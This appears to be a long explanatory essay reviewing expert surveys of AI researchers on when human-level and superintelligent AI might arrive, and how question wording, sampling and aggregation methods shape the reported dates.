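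The chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", which they described as computers designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was also sceptical about a coming "singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds, to make it easier to judge how likely each kind was.

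This is good evidence of the mood among senior AI researchers in 2009, but it is hard to use for anything more precise. Horvitz and Selman gave no vote count, probability or date. They also did not give the panel's reasons, so a reader can't tell whether the members thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or only remote, or which of the premises Chalmers later set out they would have rejected.

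The panel was not unanimous. In July 2009 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote a blog post called *The Singularity* about a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the group that examined the intelligence explosion. McAllester had told him that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected an "AI Chain Reaction", very like an intelligence explosion, in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes McAllester's own blog, where he wrote that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He thought it more rational to say that nobody could predict the date.

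At least seven of the members, including Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni, served again on AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research.

### Two polls at specialist conferences

*How long until human-level AI?* (2011), by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel, reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in Washington for researchers who aim directly at general intelligence. The median respondent gave AI even odds of passing the exams of a nine-year-old schoolchild by 2030, passing a Turing test (imitating a person in conversation) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Language models passed school exams well before 2030. AI Impacts, an organisation that collects such forecasts, adds in *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) that the dates moved by only a few years when participants imagined an extra $100 billion of funding. Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI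 research, but AI Impacts thinks people at such a conference are probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about dates.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference that their own institute at Oxford held in January 2011. They received 35 replies, from about 41% of participants. They asked when there would be a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Two people implied that it would never happen. Only eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with great caution.

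Their median respondent also gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Watson won within weeks. Another question asked for a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. One person's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, and another suggested an AI that could do AI research at a human level.

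### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they define "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps. The definition is fairly undemanding, since the machine only has to match a typical worker, not an expert, and can fail at some professions altogether. It is also ambiguous, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of work or the kinds that most people do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) started from this definition and made it stricter by extending it to all tasks.

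Of the four groups, the philosophers of AI had attended a 2011 conference and the AGI participants two conferences at Oxford in December 2012. The other two were the Greek association and the 100 most-cited living authors. The questionnaire told everyone to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It asked for the year by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, with a box marked "never" for each. The next question told them to suppose that HLMI existed and asked how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years, there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". These are the median answers:

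| Group | Invited | Answered | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
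| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. The 16.5% thought that HLMI would never become 90% likely, but they did not necessarily think it was impossible. Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated the medians. This makes little difference to the 50% date, but counting "never" as a very late year would probably have moved the 90% date past 2075. When asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is far more than the 1.2% who thought that HLMI would never be even 10% likely, and the inconsistency is unexplained.

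The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 responses. The median in every other group was 2048 or 2050. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed the early surveys, regards the most-cited authors as the only sample free of three common faults: too few AI scientists, too many enthusiasts for human-level AI, or no objective rule for choosing people. That makes the 29 responses from this group the best evidence from this period of what leading researchers expected.

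The most-cited authors' dates did not differ much from those of the AGI participants. The medians were two years apart at the 10% point, ten at the 50% point and five at the 90% point. The mean 50% dates were almost identical, 2072 for the most-cited authors and 2073 for the AGI participants, because some people in both groups named very late years.

The two groups disagreed about the takeoff. The AGI participants thought it 90% likely that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors thought it 50% likely. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, which describes the AGI participants well but overstates the most-cited authors' confidence.

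Thirty years is also too long to count as an intelligence explosion, because a machine that begins at the level of a typical worker might surpass the best people in that time through steady progress. The two-year question comes closer to testing the idea, and the most-cited authors' median of 5% fits the 2009 panel's scepticism. Bostrom's view, that a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a faster one, was therefore unusual among leading researchers when he published it in 2014.

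The same two groups disagreed even more sharply about brain emulation, on which Chalmers had based his main argument for human-level AI. Of the AGI participants, 46% listed it among the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, while none of the most-cited authors did. Among all respondents, cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, and only 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems.

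Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". So they picked 28 people who had not answered, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied, and the two who were most-cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three replies were too few to settle the question. The invitation to the most-cited authors also said that the answers would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have put off some people who thought the subject silly. About fifteen of the 100 most-cited authors are known to have given HLMI even odds by 2050, and 71 did not answer.

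The 10% date of 2022 passed without HLMI. This is not evidence against the forecast, because the respondents thought that outcome was 90% likely.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that the press was paying too much attention to Bostrom's warnings. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, choosing from four options. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

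The respondents included the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He objected that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys like the one with Müller. He combined the last two groups of Fellows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

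The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about any threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the long-run effect of HLMI, and more than half of the most-cited authors who answered gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts were not worried.

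Dafoe and Russell also denied that Bostrom's case depended on early dates. Bostrom had written that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near, and that the medians in his own surveys put too little probability on late arrival. They argued that a risk can be more than 25 years away and still deserve attention, as climate change does. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That would also have overstated the result, because a Fellow who chose a date was giving a best guess and might have been far from certain.

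In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still thought his article had contributed unique data, and said he and his critics differed on many details.

### How far the two polls conflict

The Fellows answered in March 2016, so "more than 25 years" meant after March 2041. Even the AGI participants, the most optimistic of Müller and Bostrom's groups on the 50% date, would mostly have chosen that answer. Their median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and superintelligence only a 15% chance of following within two years, which implies a chance of superintelligence by early 2041 below one half. A typical most-cited author, who expected HLMI around 2050, would have had even less reason to choose an earlier band. The 67.5% in Etzioni's poll is therefore roughly what one would expect from Müller and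 Bostrom's results.

Etzioni's answer options could not capture much of what the Fellows believed. "More than 25 years" had no upper limit, so it covered both 2045 and the year 3000. One Fellow, quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, expected superintelligence to take "Centuries most likely. But not never." Russell also chose "more than 25 years." Because Fellows could pick only one option, the results would not show whether someone who chose this one still saw, for example, a 30% chance of superintelligence before 2041.

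Superintelligence is also a much higher standard than HLMI, and Etzioni sometimes blurred the difference. In an October 2016 interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", and he used their answers to support his view that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. But his poll question was about superintelligence, and if someone expected human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2060, the poll would record only the second belief.

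The 25% who said "never" are harder to reconcile with the earlier survey. The nearest equivalent there is the 4.1% who thought HLMI would never become 50% likely, because someone who picks "never" from four options presumably thinks it the most likely outcome. Part of the gap must come from asking about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI. The most-cited authors gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, so many of them could have thought it would never come. The rest may come from who answered. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers. Neither poll can show how much of the difference is due to the question and how much to the respondents.

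When the AI researcher Toby Walsh equated Etzioni's question with the date at which HLMI becomes 90% likely, the two surveys' results looked similar, though he thought Etzioni's question was too ambiguous to support many conclusions. He also suspected that Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards early dates. In early 2017 he tested this by asking their HLMI question, with the same definition, to 200 authors from two major AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The AI authors' median date for a 50% chance was 2061 and the robotics experts' was 2065, at least eleven years later than the most-cited authors had said and more than twenty years later than the overall figure of 2040. Readers of a news website who took the same survey said 2039.

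Differences between the questionnaires may explain some of that gap. Walsh's respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation and then chose from a short list of dates, whereas Müller and Bostrom let people name any year up to 5000. But format alone is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades, since the website's readers also filled in Walsh's form and gave almost the same date as Müller and Bostrom's respondents. Etzioni was probably right that AI researchers in general expected human-level machines later than 2040, though his own poll had not asked them.

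## The AI Impacts surveys: expected dates and the effect of wording

Walsh's 2017 survey suggested that authors at the main AI conferences expected human-level machines later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. AI Impacts has surveyed conference authors on a much larger scale. In 2023, its respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents in the same survey answered a question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the 69-year gap must come mostly from the difference between the questions.

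### Who answered

For the 2016 round, which produced *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. In the summer of 2022, the team emailed a random half of the researchers who had published at the same conferences in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. Of these, 738 (17%) answered, which implies about 4,300 invitations. The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and received the 2,778 responses described earlier.

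Recruiting from different venues could by itself have affected the results, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The dates by which the two groups saw a 50% chance differed by about three months on the question about tasks and about six years on the question about occupations. Both differences are small compared with the changes between survey rounds.

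AI Impacts also tested whether a reward would raise the response rate, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It picked two random groups of 1,003 addresses and offered one group $50. That group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everybody. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and people who did not answer got at least four reminders.

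The survey gave each person a random selection of questions, including four of the 39 specific tasks, so nobody answered every question. The main question about dates received 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, though critics have sometimes taken the smaller numbers to mean that people skipped questions.

The dates below come from the first three rounds of the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025 or later. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing most of that team's results with AI Impacts' own, because the team reworded many questions and changed the definition of the main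 milestone.

### The dates

The task question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which here covers every task, whereas Müller and Bostrom's survey required only most professions. The occupation question concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

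| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The text of the paper gives 2136 for the 2016 figure that its table puts at 2138.)

The even-odds date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out during that time. The shift is unlikely to be due to chance. Among respondents who had to name a year, a comparison that discounts extreme answers puts it at 12.5 years, give or take about five. The FAOL dates are less reliable. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and the same comparison puts the change between 2022 and 2023 anywhere from 13 to 62 years. The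 apparent move to later FAOL dates between 2016 and 2022 could easily be noise.

Expectations about specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Compared with 2016, they had moved 15 of 18 tasks later. It is odd that the expected date for AI doing everything moved by 13 years when the dates for individual tasks moved by an average of one. Perhaps respondents became more confident that progress would continue beyond the listed tasks, most of which they already expected within a decade. Or perhaps people answer the general question mainly according to how impressed they are with AI at the time, and the specific questions require more thought.

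### The near-term forecasts and the position in late 2026

The 39 tasks had a fairly low threshold. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory wanted to. The 2023 respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune an open-source language model without help, and produce a song that passes for a new one by a particular artist.

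Coding agents could do the two programming tasks well before the end of 2026. The song is harder to judge because someone would have to test whether it meets the question's requirement that experienced listeners cannot tell it from a new song by an artist such as Taylor Swift.

The respondents expected six tasks to take longer than ten years. Grace and colleagues list the number of years to even odds:

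- working out the equations that govern a virtual world, 12 years (2035);
- replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper, 12 years (2035);
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house, 17 years (2040);
- researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 19 years (2042);
- proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, 22 years (2045);
- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years (2050).

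The dates respondents gave for mathematics were much too late. Many other successes have followed the Navier–Stokes solution, which alone could have been a fluke. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The respondents also expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a famous mathematical problem, but mathematics turned out to be easier.

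The forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 has fared better. In December 2026 machines cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the respondents gave a 90% chance that this would still be true by 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers all tasks, including physical ones. Its arrival depends on the last task machines master, so rapid progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence that it is close, though a machine that could do AI research might help with the remaining tasks.

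### From three answers to one curve

The team fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves. Each date in the table comes from this average curve, which no respondent saw. The individual curves belong to a family called gamma distributions, which start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set the shape of each curve.

Suppose that there are only two respondents, Ana and Ben. Ana has to give probabilities, and she says that HLMI is 50% likely within 10 years, 75% within 20 and 94% within 40. Ben has to give years, and he says that it will be 10% likely in 6 years, 50% likely in 40 and 90% likely in 133. The simplest kind of gamma curve fits both sets of answers:

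$$F_{\text{Ana}}(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}, \qquad F_{\text{Ben}}(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/40}$$

According to Ana's curve, the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10 years, and according to Ben's it halves every 40. Averaging the curves gives these results:

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 33% |
| 18.6 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 82% | 91% |

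The aggregate forecast is a 50% chance within 18.6 years. This is sooner than the midpoint between Ana's and Ben's own 50% dates, which is 25 years, because Ana's curve rises so steeply at the start. Later, Ana is almost certain, so further increases in the average come mostly from Ben's curve, and the average does not reach 90% until year 93.

The same thing happens in the real data. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts. With the original method, the HLMI curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% (2031) to 50% (2047), then another 63 to reach 80% (2110). The FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date is so late because a minority think full automation is very remote or impossible, so it doesn't describe what a typical researcher expects.

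Adamczewski checked whether the choice of curve matters. Gamma curves have two adjustable numbers and each respondent gave three points, so the fit is usually imperfect and sometimes poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the average hardly changed.

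The method of combining the curves has more effect. Using the median probability for each year instead of the average makes the forecast start lower and end higher, because a few people with extreme views no longer skew it. Adamczewski prefers this method but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

However the curves are combined, a single date hides wide disagreement. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL, the range was 20 to 200 years. Adamczewski plotted each respondent's probability that FAOL will have arrived by 2100 and found large clusters near 0% and 100%, with few people near the average.

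### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey randomly assigned each person to questions like Ana's, which ask for probabilities, or like Ben's, which ask for years, and kept them on that form throughout. The two groups were otherwise the same on average, both in the definitions they saw and in their backgrounds, so comparing their answers isolates the effect of the question's form.

Grace and colleagues drew a separate averaged curve for each half. For HLMI, the people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, and the people who gave probabilities reached it after 34. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 had found the same tendency. These are the median answers that Adamczewski reports from 2023, before any curve-fitting:

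| | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Probability within 10, 20 and 40 years (FAOL: 10, 20 and 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

The two groups' HLMI answers contradict each other. If the median person in one group reaches 50% at 20 years, then half that group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years and half thinks it is at most 50% likely, so the median probability for 20 years must be 50%. The group asked directly for that probability gave a median of 30%. People were randomly assigned and each group had more than 800 members, so chance cannot explain the difference.

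Each person saw only one form of the question, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers. But the two halves of the sample began with the same range of views, so their two sets of answers cannot both reflect those views accurately. Many respondents would presumably have given different dates if they had received the other form.

The effect of wording is sometimes large enough to turn a typical answer into an extreme one. Respondents also estimated when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. The median respondent who was asked for a probability thought this was 50% likely by 2043. Among those asked to name the year when it would become 50% likely, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

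Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. They do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the numbers in a question influence the answer. People asked about 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that these are reasonable lengths of time to wait and, if unsure, spread the probability across them. People given only percentages have to think of the years themselves, and the first round numbers that come to mind are small. Grace and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI. People who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts could test whether this happens with dates by asking some people about 20, 40 and 80 years.

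This result doesn't undermine the comparison between rounds, because every round used both forms of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts have shortened than of how many years researchers expect.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is about four times as large. Their even-odds dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in both earlier rounds. In the median answers to the year question, the gap is between 20 years and 70.

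If anything, FAOL should come first, because machines that can do every task can presumably do all the tasks in any job, and some tasks may belong to no occupation. The FAOL definition also requires only that someone could build the machines. Taken literally, the two sets of answers conflict. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or another disaster might have put FAOL later for that reason, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if there is no disruption, and FAOL a little under 20%. If disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to think there was a more than 60% chance that a catastrophe would hold up AI research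 before 2047.

Respondents may also have had different kinds of work in mind. After testing the questions, the team thought that people might imagine physical labour when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The survey asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and their answers give this idea only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many researchers seem to have thought that jobs like their own would be among the last to be automated.

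Naming such an occupation could have changed the forecast. People in the FAOL group first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a late occupation and estimated its date, and then did the same for full automation. Anyone who has just thought hard about the job that is hardest to automate will probably be more cautious about all jobs. This seems a good explanation for part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because respondents gave dates for the four jobs before they had to think of a late one, and they put surgeons and AI researchers after 2050, already later than the HLMI date. Asking about even one occupation seems to produce later answers than asking about every task.

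Another suggestion is that people read FAOL as a forecast of what employers will do, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. "Task" is abstract, while "surgeon" brings to mind hospitals, regulators and patients, who might resist a machine long after it worked. If so, the FAOL date is a forecast of adoption rather than of AI's abilities, and both answers could be coherent, because machines might be able to do every task in 2047 and still not have replaced every worker by 2116.

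The existing data can't show which explanation is right. The two questions differ in their wording, their assumptions and what comes before them, so the random split measures only the combined effect of these differences. Researchers could separate the effects by asking some people the HLMI question after the questions about the four occupations, or by adding the assumption about disruption to the FAOL question.

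The 2023 respondents also expected HLMI in 2047, but the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem only in 2050. HLMI should not come first, because a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do what the best mathematicians do. Different people answered the two questions, and three years is a small gap, but the order suggests that respondents did not base their HLMI date on the hardest task they could imagine. They may have thought of something looser, such as machines that are generally better than people.

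Respondents also said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call this a very rough estimate, because human-level performance in most areas of AI need not mean human-level performance at everything.

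Adamczewski proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight, into one forecast. The middle respondent's probability in this forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for combining the answers is to make it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the new analysis, and the organisation plans to use the code in future rounds.

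The combined date of 2073 depends on the two wordings the survey used, and adding a third would change it, so it is not a better estimate of what researchers believe than the two separate dates. Reporting each date with its question is more informative.

### Criticism of the surveys

Critics have said that a response rate of 15% is too low. In its FAQ, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A similarly large survey of AI researchers by University College London, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that the rate is normal, but the people who answered may still not be typical of those invited.

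AI Impacts' checks on who took part are more convincing. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished. This means that few people can have left because they objected to what they read. In 2022, the team also sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were similar, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment.

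Much of AI Impacts' defence of its surveys concerns their best-known result, a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, which is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. The known biases in the date forecasts are either small or ones whose correction would make the forecast earlier. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and respondents who had studied there expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

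Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing risk carefully, and they did not have to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

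Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask about this. According to the FAQ, half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before seeing any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for the questions about what would follow HLMI, including those on an intelligence explosion. It does not apply to the dates, since the team counted the answers of people who wrote "never" or gave HLMI a probability of zero. But his refusal does show that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of invitees used it, which is too few to estimate how common such refusals are. Two of the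 12 gave reasons of this kind, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers, and suspected that busy senior people were underrepresented. She was right about that, but it doesn't seem to have affected the dates, because respondents with many citations and those with few gave similar forecasts for HLMI. Her objection about the ethics conferences still holds, and the results describe people who publish technical work.

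Other critics questioned the surveys' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised answers are public, and Adamczewski used them to redo the analysis. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but not the choice of questions.

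Non-response is probably a smaller problem for the dates than wording. By the rule described earlier, non-response would cause an error as large as the 17-year gap between the year and probability questions only if the 85% who did not reply expected HLMI about 20 years later, on average, than those who did. Matching the gap between tasks and occupations would require a difference of about 80 years. Grace lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions first among the surveys' most serious weaknesses.

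## The AI Impacts questions on an intelligence explosion

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked random subsets of its survey respondents the same three questions about an intelligence explosion. In 2023, the median respondent to one question gave an argument for an explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median respondent to another gave only a 10% chance that vastly better machines would exist within two years of HLMI. These answers are compatible because the questions differ in their assumptions, the outcome to be predicted and the time allowed for it.

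### The wording and the results

In the argument question, AI Impacts described an argument that it attributed to "some people". According to this argument, once AI does "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology in general, and the improvement of AI along with it. In under five years, this loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents chose one of five bands to answer the question, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

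The speed-up question began, "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." Respondents gave the probability that the "rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", for example by "a factor of ten", because of machine intelligence. They gave one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

The superintelligence question had the same opening assumption and the same two periods. Here the event was the existence of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", defined in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

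| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument question: number answering | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Speed-up question: number answering | 225 | 339 | 298 |
| Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
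| Median chance within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Superintelligence question: number answering | 214 | 371 | 282 |
| Median chance within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

(A few people answered only half of a two-part question, and the table gives the larger count.)

The median answer to the argument question was "about even chance" in every round, but that was not the typical view. In 2023, the four lower bands each drew between 20% and 24% of respondents, close to the 20% expected if people had chosen at random, and only the top band was unpopular. The 2016 median narrowly fell at "about even chance", since 49% of respondents had chosen one of the two lowest bands.

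Answers to the other two questions varied just as widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that, for the two-year period, the middle half of the 2016 answers ranged from 5% to 50% for the speed-up and from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines.

These opinions hardly changed between rounds. If we count everyone in a band at its midpoint, the average probability that the argument is correct was 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. But researchers' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which implies that an intelligence explosion, if there is one, would also come earlier.

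### Why an even chance and a low chance are compatible

In 2023 each participant received only one of the three questions, so nobody answered both "about even" and 10%. In 2016 some people answered more than one, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, it is still reasonable to ask whether one person could hold all the median opinions at once, and there are several reasons why someone could.

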